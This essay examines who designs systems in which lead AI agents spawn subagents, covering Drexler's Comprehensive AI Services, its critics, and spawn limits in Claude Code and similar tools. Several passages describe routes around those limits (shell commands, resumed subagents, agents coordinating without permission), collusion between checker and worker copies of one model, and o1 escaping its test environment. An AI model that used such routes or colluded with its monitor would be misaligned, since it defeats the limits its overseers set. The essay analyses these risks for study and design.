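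Descriptions can also mislead a controller when the services are identical. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered language models pairs of tools that did the same thing. Rewording one description could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use that tool more than ten times as often as the other. Even when the descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80% of cases and the one listed second in 14%. The tools were simple functions and the models are now old, but Claude Code's lead agent also relies on descriptions when it chooses among subagent types. Providers have an obvious commercial reason to exploit this, especially where the descriptions come from tool servers run by other firms.

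Su and colleagues ran each model on ten sample tasks and had another model write its description based on those runs, rather than using providers' claims. Orchestrator could then work with models that weren't used in its training, and it outscored the other controllers given the same unfamiliar pool. However, it scored only 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam with that pool, compared with 37.1 with the usual one. The new pool didn't include GPT-5, so we can't tell from the drop how much a ten-task description misses.

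*Maestro* (2026) argues for training a controller to choose models rather than matching each request to the most similar description. Matching picks a model and a skill separately, while a trained controller can learn which combinations work and change its choice after seeing a result. Training raised Maestro's accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%, which shows that routing can be learned but doesn't measure how well matching would have done.

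### Choices that stay with the catalogue's builders

In all these systems, people decide what the controller can choose from. HuggingGPT's plans could use only task types its developers had listed, and the download ranking removed most models before ChatGPT made its selection. Ruan and colleagues chose AOrchestra's models, tools and limit of ten attempts. Su and colleagues decided that cost and speed would count in the reward. Perplexity Computer, a commercial system that sends parts of a task to specialised agents, works from a list of approved integrations, according to IBM Think's *When one AI model isn’t enough*.

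Builders can also restrict the form of the controller's decisions. *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration* (2025) has its controller select from a closed vocabulary, so software can check each decision before acting on it. Plans written in free text or code are harder to validate and audit.

Within those limits, however, ChatGPT may combine models in a way that no person has considered. The user asked only to hear a description of a photograph, and ChatGPT determined that this request needed two models and selected them. The people who published the captioning model and the speech model hadn't arranged for them to work together, and Shen and colleagues connected ChatGPT to the repository without knowing what users would ask for.

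Users may not know that a system combines several models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a commercial product, based partly on the Conductor, that customers call as if it were a single model. Fugu internally selects models, delegates work to them and checks the results. Customers can exclude models or providers from the pool, for example to meet privacy rules, but Fugu decides which of the remaining models to use for each request.

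## The view that people assemble AI services deliberately

The first answer to who designs a composition of AI services is the people who assemble them. This answer predates language models that start one another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to a picture then common in AI safety, in which research ends in one machine that has its own goals and improves itself until nobody can control it. In the preface he calls agency "optional". He considers the problem of what AI systems might choose to do fairly tractable, which leaves the question of what people will choose to do with them.

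### What counts as a service

Drexler defines services in chapter 3 as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client can be a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Checking one claim in an investor update fits this description, since the checker has a limited number of tool calls and finishes when it returns a line about one figure. Raising the company's share price does not, because there is always more to do and more to spend on it.

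The limits apply to the task, and a system can have any level of ability in performing it. A translation system might draw on a superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would lead a capable system to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Drexler replies in chapter 19 that this holds for goals that concern the indefinite future. A system with one sentence to translate gains nothing from acquiring a data centre. In chapter 8, he adds that developers who optimise a system for a bounded task, and count computing costs against it, will remove abilities that the task doesn't need.

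Agents can be services too. Drexler includes stable, task-oriented agents among the things that services would build, and a Claude Code subagent fits his description well because the harness starts it on demand and it ends after doing one job. He contrasts services with what he calls an AGI agent, a single system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals and modifies itself.

### Why somebody would have to choose to build a general agent

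Drexler argues that a collection of narrow services can add up to general intelligence, because developing a new service is itself a task. If some services can do it, the collection can extend on demand to any task its members don't yet cover, and no single service needs every ability.

Chapter 6 deals with the worry that the collection would itself behave as one agent. Theorists often model a rational agent as assigning a number $u$, its utility, to every outcome $o_i$ and picking the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_i p(o_i \mid a)\,u(o_i)$. Drexler points out that a group of such agents need not maximise any utility function. In a standard example from voting theory, three agents who rank plans $A > B > C$, $B > C > A$ and $C > A > B$ choose between them by majority vote. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No numbers can satisfy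 $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, so the group has no utility function even though each member has one.

That shows only that a collection needn't act as one agent, and the argument is weaker for today's hierarchies. Subagents report to a lead agent rather than voting, and the lead agent decides what to do with their results, so one model's choices can give the whole team a consistent direction. Drexler also notes that a client facing several agents can consult one of them or its competitor. Most users of a lead agent, however, deal only with that agent. Reviewer and skeptic agents restore some of the independence he had in mind, but less when the lead agent writes their briefs.

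The economic argument is stronger. Drexler argues in chapter 12 that buyers want a car driven, a spacecraft designed or a theorem proved, and that military and commercial competition rewards whoever provides these services best. Neither the demand nor the competition calls for a machine with open-ended goals. He argues in chapter 13 that such a machine would also be harder to build, because one system would have to do everything the services do separately, and its goals would have to motivate every useful task and nothing else.

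A general agent is then one possible product among many, and building it takes extra work. Drexler expects that somebody will want one enough to do that work. He mentions scientific curiosity and a long-standing wish to build such a machine as motives, and thinks people will probably succeed unless others actively prevent it. His case for deliberate assembly therefore rests on incentives, since he thinks general agents are possible but not the easiest or most profitable products to build.

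On the deliberate-assembly view, services become an agent only when people choose to make them one. Drexler does not go that far. He warns in chapter 11 that some configurations of stable components could behave in unexpected ways, and in chapter 14 that connected services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. In chapter 4, he uses the word "deliberate" in recommending that developers deliberately keep to the services pattern because it is safer.

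### Services that coordinate other services

Drexler writes directly about services that manage other services. In the introduction, he says that some providers offer "the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". In chapter 13, he adds that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest behind a seamless interface, so that the whole could behave much as people had imagined a well-aligned general agent would. He comes closest to describing runtime composition in chapter 19, where his list of bounded tasks includes asking users what they want, selecting and configuring systems to provide it, supplying resources and monitoring quality. A lead agent that picks models, writes briefs and checks results does most of these tasks.

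Drexler didn't expect people to keep doing such work by hand, either. In chapter 10, he predicts that human roles in AI development will shift from technical implementation to describing tasks in general terms and evaluating performance. A user who asks Claude for a checked draft and then reads the result is roughly in that position. According to Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service can create another by training a new system or by combining existing services, which is what a lead agent does.

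Runtime composition therefore falls within CAIS, as long as the coordinator's own task has limits. A coordinator's limits are less secure than a translator's. Drexler repeats AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's observation that a narrow goal can produce an enormous subgoal. A machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Anthropic's early lead agent made a small version of this mistake when it started 50 subagents for a simple query. The user had asked a bounded question but had set no limit on the work, so Anthropic's prompts or the harness had to set one.

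Large general-purpose models have also changed what the services are. Drexler pictured specialists with different abilities, so that an efficient translation system couldn't plan a route for a car. Today the lead agent and its subagents often run on the same model, with a translator differing from a route planner only in its instructions, context and tools. The harness can deny the translator access to the car, but the underlying model can still plan a route.

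Copies of one model may also check each other less well. In chapter 20, Drexler says that similarity among systems, such as a shared history, makes collusion easier and that diversity disrupts it. A skeptic that runs on the same model as the worker it is checking may therefore collude with it more easily than a different model would, even though the skeptic's fresh context window helps it notice errors.

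Four years after the report, when large language models were in wide use, Drexler restated the argument in terms of compositions of AI systems. He described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, which fits a composition that changes from task to task. He has also denied that he meant to dismiss worries about agents, and says in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that their importance is "assumed, not debated". The post argues that anyone who can build aligned general systems could probably build misaligned agents by the same methods. This is compatible with Drexler's view, since a person would still choose to build them.

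### Why critics expected agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition favours agent AIs over tool AIs. Tool AIs only compute and leave the actions to people, while agent AIs act on their own and learn how to learn. Branwen expects tthe tools to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable, because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Even checking a fact involves choices, such as which file to open next and when to stop looking. An AI that makes these choices itself will usually do better than one that can only use the pages somebody pasted in.

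The market has largely confirmed this. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI laboratories are making their systems agentic because users want it. But Branwen argues against AI that never acts, and some of Drexler's services do act, such as self-driving cars. Branwen's argument therefore shows that services will act, but not whether they will pursue anything beyond the task. The website's more troubling example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, though it did so to complete its assigned work.

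In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo described a dilemma for Drexler's model. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo doubted that people could go on designing the combinations, because many tasks don't divide cleanly. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. If people had to specify each module's role and connections, or even understand them, he expected the result to be "very uncompetitive" with a system that learned them.

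Experience since then partly supports Ngo. The Conductor, which learned how to combine its workers, outperformed each of them working alone. However, language models instruct one another in ordinary language, so a person can still read what each subagent was told to do. Ngo expected both human design and human comprehension of the parts to become uncompetitive, but so far only human design has clearly become less competitive.

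Ngo also described something close to a lead agent. Combining modules to handle new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, so developers might train an "overseer service" to do it. If the overseer had goals, it could use the modules to pursue them. Developers might not be able to keep its tasks short, because complex plans could take arbitrarily long to carry out. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

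Today's lead agents use a general model's knowledge to combine other models, and some products are now designed for jobs that last several days. The fact that a lead agent spawns subagents doesn't show whether it has goals beyond its task.

Ngo expected people to lose their role in the system even if the overseer was harmless. Once one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Someone may then give the remaining system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

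In chapter 27, though, Drexler predicts that senior people will keep strategic decisions for themselves, because those depend more on quality than on speed and an AI can propose options without making the choice. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters. Whether to start a sixth subagent is clearly a tactical decision, so Drexler's own argument implies that people will leave it to the model.

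Shah agreed that services would come before general agents but doubted that the services would stay ahead. He thought deep learning had shown that a system trained end to end on a whole task beats one that people assemble from parts, as had happened in computer vision and language processing. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could make one.

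The outcome so far is mixed. General models have replaced many specialized ones, but developers now run many instances of a general model at once, partly because a large job doesn't fit in one context window.

Drexler separates learning from performance, so that a released system can be software that no longer changes. Shah also worries that such a system may still plan while it runs, especially if it has an external memory. Anthropic's lead agent planned this way, using its saved research plan.

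Below Shah's summary, the AI safety writer Wei Dai asked why nobody would make a general agent by "cobbling together a bunch of AI services" as soon as they could. Dai imagined someone modifying a service that wrote plans for people to approve so that it wrote plans for machines to carry out. Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an agent could do nothing the services couldn't already do, but Shah himself disagreed. He also conceded that Drexler's reasons for expecting general agents to be harder to build weren't strong enough to convince everyone. In Dai's scenario, a person still connects the services, which a lead agent can now do itself.

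### Three readings of "deliberate"

The deliberate-assembly view holds that people choose how AI services are combined, and that the resulting systems don't pursue open-ended goals people haven't given them. Composition at runtime bears on the first claim. When Doubleword's lead model designed a team of readers to audit some code, no person chose the team, but the team had no goal beyond the audit. Refuting the whole view would require a composition that people didn't choose and that also pursued open-ended goals they hadn't given it. How much a spawning model weakens the first claim depends on what "deliberate" means.

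The claim that people assemble AI services deliberately could mean that people choose each structure, as a programmer does when writing a fixed pipeline. This reading is false of a model that spawns subagents, because the model divides the work only after the user has made the request. But defenders of CAIS can give up this reading without losing much, since Drexler himself had services select and configure systems.

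A weaker version of the view is that people choose the system that then decides how to combine AI services. This is still true when a model starts subagents at runtime, because Anthropic's staff built the tool that starts them and a user or an employer decided to run Claude Code. It would be false if models assembled other models by means that nobody had provided for that purpose.

But it also offers less reassurance. One decision to release a feature covers every composition that its users' models will ever create, and the people who made the decision can't inspect them all. Assembly also takes less effort now. Drexler thought people had little reason to build general agents, partly because of the extra work. A lead agent is far from the self-modifying machine he had in mind, but it can add another agent to a team with a single tool call, so the effort of assembly no longer deters anyone.

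"Deliberate" could also mean that people could have foreseen the structures, whether or not they chose them. A developer who gives a model the means to start subagents can foresee that it will sometimes start too many, but it would have been much harder to foresee that Cursor's first swarm would write three separate SQL packages. Models that spawn subagents therefore contradict this reading for particular structures, but mostly not for general kinds of structure. Drexler's view requires only that developers can foresee the general kinds. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and relies on developers to notice which architectures produce them and avoid those.

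Developers can notice such interactions only once they occur, which is a problem for Drexler's safety argument whoever counts as the assembler. He notes that stable products made for a specific purpose "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing", and that developers can test whole systems as well as their components. With a spawning model, they can test the lead agent, the tools and the harness in advance, but not the team the lead agent will put together next month for a draft that doesn't exist yet. If the user saves a workflow and runs it again, somebody can test that structure before its second run. Otherwise, developers have to judge the lead agent from a sample of the teams it has designed and hope that the next one is similar.

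## The view that developers design through permissions and limits

On this view, developers are the designers because they can set rules that every team created by a lead agent has to follow, even though they can't inspect a team before it exists. For example, when Claude creates a tree of agents to check an investor update, nobody at Anthropic has drawn that tree, but it has to fit within Anthropic's decisions about whether a subagent can start others and how many can run at once.

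There is a good case for calling this design. Unlike a rule in a prompt, which works only if the model follows it, a limit in the harness holds whatever the model outputs. A subagent with no means of starting other agents can't start any, whatever its brief says and however it was trained. The limit also covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Setting the spawn depth constrains every structure that the product's users will get, whereas writing a fixed pipeline determines one structure for one kind of job.

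### The settings in three products

The most basic setting is whether an agent has a tool for starting other agents. In ClickHouse, the person building an agent has to switch subagents on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives the main agent the tool by default, but a user can deny it or block particular types of subagent. Anyone defining a new type can also omit the tool from that type's tools, for example to stop a reviewer from delegating.

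An allowlist limits an agent to starting the types of subagent it names. Anthropic supports one for the agent that runs the main session, so a user could let that agent start only "worker" and "researcher" subagents. But the harness ignores an allowlist in a subagent's own definition, so the user can't use one to restrict what those workers and researchers start.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, assigns roles by depth. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, agents at depths 1 to 4 are orchestrators by default and have tools for starting children and checking on them. Agents at depth 5 are leaves and don't have those tools. If the user changes the maximum depth, existing sessions gain or lose the tools accordingly. Claude Code similarly withholds the Agent tool from a subagent at its own limit, so the subagent has to do the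 work itself and return one summary.

The main default values in November 2026 were as follows.

| Setting | Claude Code | OpenClaw | ClickHouse |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Levels below the main agent | 3 | 5 | At most 5 |
| Number of agents | 20 running at once in a session | 5 active children per agent, and 8 running at once per parent | 50 different agents loaded in a run |
| Agents a parent can start | Any type that nobody has blocked | Agents that the allowlist permits | Up to 10 listed agents, plus copies of itself if the builder allows them |
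| Access | Main conversation's permission rules | Tool policy inherited when the child starts | Only agents that the user can already see |

Subagents usually inherit permissions from the agent that spawned them, and this can override a subagent's stricter settings. Suppose a subagent is set to ask the user before it edits a file. If the main conversation is in auto mode, where a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, the harness ignores that setting and runs the subagent in auto mode too. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on three of its plans from 14 August. One agent can't loosen another's permissions by messaging it, though, and no message from an agent counts as the user's approval.

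Claude Code also withholds some tools from every subagent except a fork, including the tools for asking the user a question and starting a workflow script. Since June 2026, a permission rule can stop Claude from starting subagents on a particular model, such as Opus.

Users can also limit spending without restricting how subagents branch. In July, Anthropic (2026) extended Claude Code's optional spending cap to subagents. Once a session reaches the user's cap, Claude can't start more subagents, and those running in the background stop.

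### Claude Code's changing rule on nesting

Anthropic introduced custom subagents on 24 July 2025. Six days later, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), it fixed "unintended access to the recursive agent tool". For the next ten months, Claude Code's subagents were not supposed to start others. *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a post by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, says this rule stood for two years, but custom subagents were less than eleven months old when it ended.

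Anthropic ended the rule on 10 June 2026 with the release described in *v2.1.172*, then revised the limits repeatedly over the next two months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| :- | :- |
| 10 June | Subagents can start others, to a depth of five |
| 18 June | The depth limit also covers subagents that the lead agent waits for |
| 7 July | Agents become less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent |
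| 17 July | A session can start 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July | Nesting is off by default, and 20 subagents can run at once |
| 24 July | The default depth becomes three |
| 7 August | Anthropic removes the limit of 200 |

Anthropic (2026) said in June that it had capped the depth "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". It introduced the limit of 200 to stop runaway delegation loops, and the limit of 20 so that one message couldn't start an unlimited number of background agents. When it removed the limit of 200, it said long sessions would no longer block new subagents.

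This supports the view that developers are designing something, because they set limits for stated reasons and revised them within weeks, as an engineer revises a part after a test. But the default depth went from five to one to three in just over six weeks, which suggests that Anthropic didn't know beforehand which structures it wanted to allow.

### How much room a cap leaves

Suppose each agent can have five children, and there can be five levels below the main agent. The main agent starts 5 subagents, each of which starts 5 more, and so on:

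$$5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 = 3{,}905$$

More generally, with $b$ children per agent and $d$ levels, the number of descendants is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} b^k = \frac{b^{d+1} - b}{b - 1}$$

By default, OpenClaw allows each parent five children and allows five levels of subagents. It counts only active children, so all 3,905 descendants can exist at the same time. Its separate limit of eight running children per parent makes no difference, because no parent has more than five. When a child finishes, its parent can start another, so the total over a long session could be higher.

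Small changes to these settings greatly change the number of possible descendants. Reducing the depth from five to three lowers the maximum to 155. Keeping five levels but allowing each parent 20 children, the most OpenClaw permits, raises it to 3,368,420, although by default only eight of each parent's children would run at once.

Claude Code's limit of 20 applies to the whole session, however deep the tree is. OpenClaw's limit of 5 applies to each parent separately, so its defaults allow almost 200 times as many agents at once. ClickHouse allows five levels, but a run may never reach that limit because it can load only 50 agents. If a parent lists ten agents and each of those lists ten different ones, the first two levels below the parent already contain 110.

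The number of agents is also a poor guide to how many choices remain. Take five children per agent again, treat all the agents as interchangeable, and count only the possible shapes of the tree. With one level, there are six shapes, because the main agent can start anywhere from zero to five subagents. With two levels, each of those subagents can itself have any of the six shapes. If each child can have any of $n$ shapes, the number of possible trees is $\binom{n+5}{5}$, so for one, two and three levels the results are

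$$\binom{6}{5} = 6, \qquad \binom{11}{5} = 462, \qquad \binom{467}{5} \approx 181 \text{ billion}$$

A cap of five children and three levels therefore leaves the lead agent about 181 billion shapes to choose from. To check thirty claims, the agent could give them all to one subagent, give six each to five subagents, or start five subagents that divide their shares further. The cap rules out having a thousand checkers report directly to the lead agent, but it doesn't determine which of the permitted arrangements the agent uses.

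### What limits leave to the model

Most of these settings govern how many agents there are and what they can reach, but not what the lead agent tells its subagents. Even when a user picks the subagent for a job in Claude Code, Claude writes the brief.

A team can be well within its limits and still divide the work badly. In Anthropic's semiconductor example, two of only three subagents duplicated each other's work. A cap low enough to prevent that would have limited the lead agent to one subagent. A depth limit of five also allows an agent to pass its entire task to a single subagent, which passes it to another, until the fifth does the work. Anthropic's change of 7 July made this behaviour less likely without changing the caps.

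Defenders of the view reply that limits on access restrict what any brief can achieve, since a subagent with no means of editing the ledger can't change it even if the lead agent tells it to. They add that developers can also influence briefs and team sizes through instructions. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), an independent record of the product's releases, reports that on 19 July Anthropic began telling Claude not to start subagents unless the user asks for them, and that a request for "thorough" work was no longer enough.

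The second reply weakens the original case, though, because an instruction isn't a limit. It works only through the model's tendency to follow it. In Claude's workflow scripts, for example, the harness allows up to 1,000 agents per run by default, but since 24 July Claude has also had a guideline, which Anthropic calls advisory, to aim for fewer than 15. The size of an ordinary workflow therefore probably depends far more on how Claude applies the guideline than on the hard limit.

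### Who can change a limit

"Developers" covers several groups. Anthropic chooses the defaults, but an organisation can deploy its own subagent definitions, which override any that its staff have written under the same names. An individual user can set the number of concurrent subagents to any positive whole number. Anthropic's next release may change the default again, so a composition that is impossible now may become possible within days, as happened with nesting in the week of 21 July.

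This makes it harder to name a single designer, but a person still decides each of these changes. The product's developers may also limit the changes other people can make. For example, an OpenClaw user can set a maximum of one to five levels.

A model that could raise its own limits would be a more serious problem. Claude Code keeps many of its settings in ordinary files, which Claude can edit. According to Anthropic, Claude's file tools prompt for approval before editing the user's settings files, and since 30 October they have also done so before editing the local copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings. This keeps the decision with people, provided they read the request before approving it.

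### Routes around a limit

A limit on starting agents works only if it covers every way of starting one. Claude Code's first depth limit did not. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) described the five-level limit as applying to background chains, in which the lead agent keeps working while its subagents run. Matins (2026), a daily summary of software releases, reported that foreground chains, in which the lead agent waits, had no depth limit until 18 June. The limit therefore covered only background chains for about a week.

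The limit of 20 has several exceptions too:

- It doesn't apply in ultracode, a mode that users can turn on.
- Resuming a finished subagent takes up a place without checking whether one is free, so the number running can go past 20.
- A fork that the user starts also takes a place, but the limit never blocks it.
- Agents in workflow scripts and agent teams have separate limits.

Claude Code can also run as a shell command, even from inside one of its own sessions. The limit of 20 applies only to subagents that Claude starts with the Agent tool, so an agent with permission to run shell commands could, in principle, start a new instance outside that limit. The permission rules for shell commands would still apply, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to restrict the shell as well. Agents may also reach other agents in ways that no developer intended, as the agents that coordinated without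 permission in July 2026 did, or reach agents that another firm runs under its own limits.

Anthropic closed the foreground gap in about a week, so a gap needn't last. But developers have to find a gap before they can close it. To know what compositions their limits allow, they need to know every way one instance can start or contact another, and each new feature can add one. Claude Code gained messaging between separate sessions the same day it lost the limit of 200.

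### Whether constraint counts as design

All these objections apply to ordinary design too. An architect decides where the walls and doors go, but not what people say in the rooms. An employer might let each manager hire up to five people, limit the organisation to three levels of staff, and leave managers to write the job descriptions. Most people would say this employer had designed the organisation. A regulator who limits building heights shapes a city without drawing any of its buildings, even if some builders find loopholes and the next government changes the rule.

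The comparison works, but it leaves much of the design to somebody else. The employer designed the organisation, but a manager who fills the five places with two accountants and three engineers has designed a team. If the team turns out to need a lawyer, that is mainly the manager's mistake. Similarly, Anthropic is responsible for allowing subagents to nest, but it has much less claim to have designed the particular group of agents that Claude starts for a draft.

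Setting limits can also amount to designing the structure. If a developer allows only one level of subagents, one type with a fixed prompt, and exactly one subagent per claim, the result is close to a fixed pipeline written by a programmer. Loosening any of these limits leaves a decision to the model, so the developers' share of the design depends on how strict the limits are. This differs between products and, in Claude Code, from one week to the next.

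### Evidence that limits decide outcomes

A limit has no effect if the model would have stayed below it anyway. The most direct evidence of a limit's effect would be how often runs reach it. In 2025, Anthropic's Research feature typically started three to five subagents at once, so a limit of 20 would rarely have affected a system like that. Claude Code's limit of 200 subagents per session probably did affect some users, since Anthropic removed it and told them that long sessions would no longer refuse new subagents. Companies that run such products could count these refusals by type of task, because an overall average could hide the few very large runs that the limits exist to prevent.

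To separate the effect of the limits from that of the model, researchers could give the same tasks to two models, each with a maximum depth of one and then of three, and compare the resulting trees of subagents. If the trees changed a lot with the limit but little with the model, this would support the view that developers design them. ToolOrchestra offers some evidence against this view, because GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B had the same permissions but relied on very different models. But it didn't vary the limits, so it can't show how much a tighter limit would have mattered.

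In July 2026, Claude Code cut its default nesting depth from five to one, which banned nesting, and then raised it to three, all within four days. This is close to a natural experiment, but other changes happened at about the same time. The limit of 20 took effect with the ban, two days after the instruction to delegate less, and the default of three arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 5. Comparing only sessions on an older model would rule out the effect of the new model, but not the effects of the other changes.

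Researchers would also have to examine the finished work as well as the tree. A subagent at the depth limit does its task alone, so a lower limit might produce a smaller tree but the same checked draft. To show that a numerical limit decides outcomes, an experiment would have to find a difference in errors, cost or the agents' actions. The effect of limits on access should be easier to show. If no agent on the team can write to the ledger, its figures will stay the same however the lead agent divides the work.

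## The view that fan-out is more computation, not a new agent

Both answers so far assume that a composition needs a designer, but there may be very little to design. When Claude starts ten subagents to check an investor update, it could be using more computation on the same request, as it does when it reasons for longer. If so, the deliberate-assembly view still holds, because people chose to deploy one agent and that agent then reasoned in parallel.

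Each subagent is still an agent in the technical sense, since it uses tools in a loop. On this view, though, starting one adds no new party with its own aims, and the team is no more goal-directed than a single instance would have been.

### Why ten instances might be one system

The instances are often copies of one model, so they share everything it learned in training and differ only in their tools and the text they have received. They all work on one request and normally stop when it is finished.

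The checkers also don't need to run at the same time. A harness could run all ten one after another, and a checker that exchanges no messages with the others would receive the same input either way. The lead agent would get the same kind of reports, only later. If the checkers do exchange messages, the harness can have them take turns. Most people would say that a model is one agent taking notes if it checks three claims, writes down its findings, clears its context window and moves on to the next three.

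A single agent on a long job already works much like a lead agent with subagents, because the harness summarises older text when the context window fills up. If the agent is checking a list of claims, its context at the thirtieth may contain no more detail about how it checked the first than a lead agent's context contains about a subagent's work. It is hard to say why a lead agent with ten subagents should count as eleven agents if a single agent working from summaries counts as one.

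Not every composition fits this description. HuggingGPT's captioning and speech models weren't copies of ChatGPT, and some of Cursor's swarms used one company's model to plan and another's to do the work. Running the checkers in sequence could also give a different result if, for example, a colleague corrects the ledger halfway through.

### How much of the gain comes from computation

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers. Researchers found that this made it far more capable than earlier models, and AI companies began to spend more computation on each answer. The newsletter Understanding AI describes swarms as another way to turn computing power into better results. The idea dates to at least June 2025, when Latent Space published *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher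 who works on multi-agent reasoning.

Anthropic's analysis of its Research feature, from the same month, is the best-known evidence for this view. On BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

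But a correlation with token use doesn't show that tokens alone produced the gain. If teams use several times as many tokens as single agents and also score higher, token use will statistically explain much of the difference in scores, even if the teams did better because they divided the question well. A good division of work may also let a system use more tokens productively, when a single agent would have repeated itself.

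The choice of model also mattered a lot. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Both models are now well out of date, but the result suggests that a token from one model may improve performance much more than a token from another.

### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The most striking case for fan-out is a claimed mathematical proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* claimed that an internal system had proved that one can.

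According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first ran nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations. It then ran roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and these agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. They sent one message for about every 48,000 tokens they produced, so they seem to have done most of their work between messages.

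Brown, however, said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", adding that OpenAI had "trained a very powerful model". He had no evidence that the job needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive.

Brown has spent years on multi-agent research, so he has no obvious reason to play it down, although his remark is good publicity for OpenAI's model. His figure is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because there is no smaller run to compare. He also attributes most of the result to the quality of the model, which is different from saying that the swarm succeeded by using more computation.

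The proof remains OpenAI's claim. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not yet accepted the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

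### What a hundred agents buy

Economists have a way to describe how much faster a job goes when more people work on it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to swarms. If one agent needs time $T$, then $N$ agents need

$$\frac{T}{N^{\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the "stepping on toes" parameter. At $\lambda = 1$, the agents never get in each other's way, and 100 of them finish 100 times as fast. At $\lambda = 0$, the extra agents don't help at all. The total work is the number of agents multiplied by the time each one spends, so compared with a single agent it grows by a factor of $N^{1-\lambda}$.

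| $\lambda$ | 100 agents: speed | 100 agents: total work | 10,000 agents: speed | 10,000 agents: total work |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 100 times | The same | 10,000 times | The same |
| 0.7 | About 25 times | About 4 times | About 630 times | About 16 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | 100 times |

Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he says is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. In principle, anyone can estimate $\lambda$ by timing teams of different sizes on the same task. If 16 agents finish four times as fast as one, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Understanding AI reports Ord's range but not his calculation, so the range is best treated as rough.

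The formula also helps estimate how long one agent would take to do a swarm's work in sequence. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked for a total of up to 880,000 hours, so one agent would take up to about a century to repeat every step. But a single agent wouldn't need to repeat the duplicated work. If Ord's range also applied to OpenAI's unreleased model, which is only a guess, one agent would need between one year and just over six.

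Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit the idea that fan-out mostly makes work faster. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents help much less with solving harder tasks than with finishing a given task faster. To illustrate diminishing returns, he calculates that doubling output takes four times the input if output grows as the square root of input, 32 times if the exponent is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding at best the same fixed gain, but concedes that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

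None of this proves that a single agent would always finish a task eventually. Ord's formula assumes it would, because $T$ is the time one agent needs to finish. In a study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, only a team completed one of the tasks, but comparisons at equal cost are needed to show whether that holds more widely.

### When speed becomes capability

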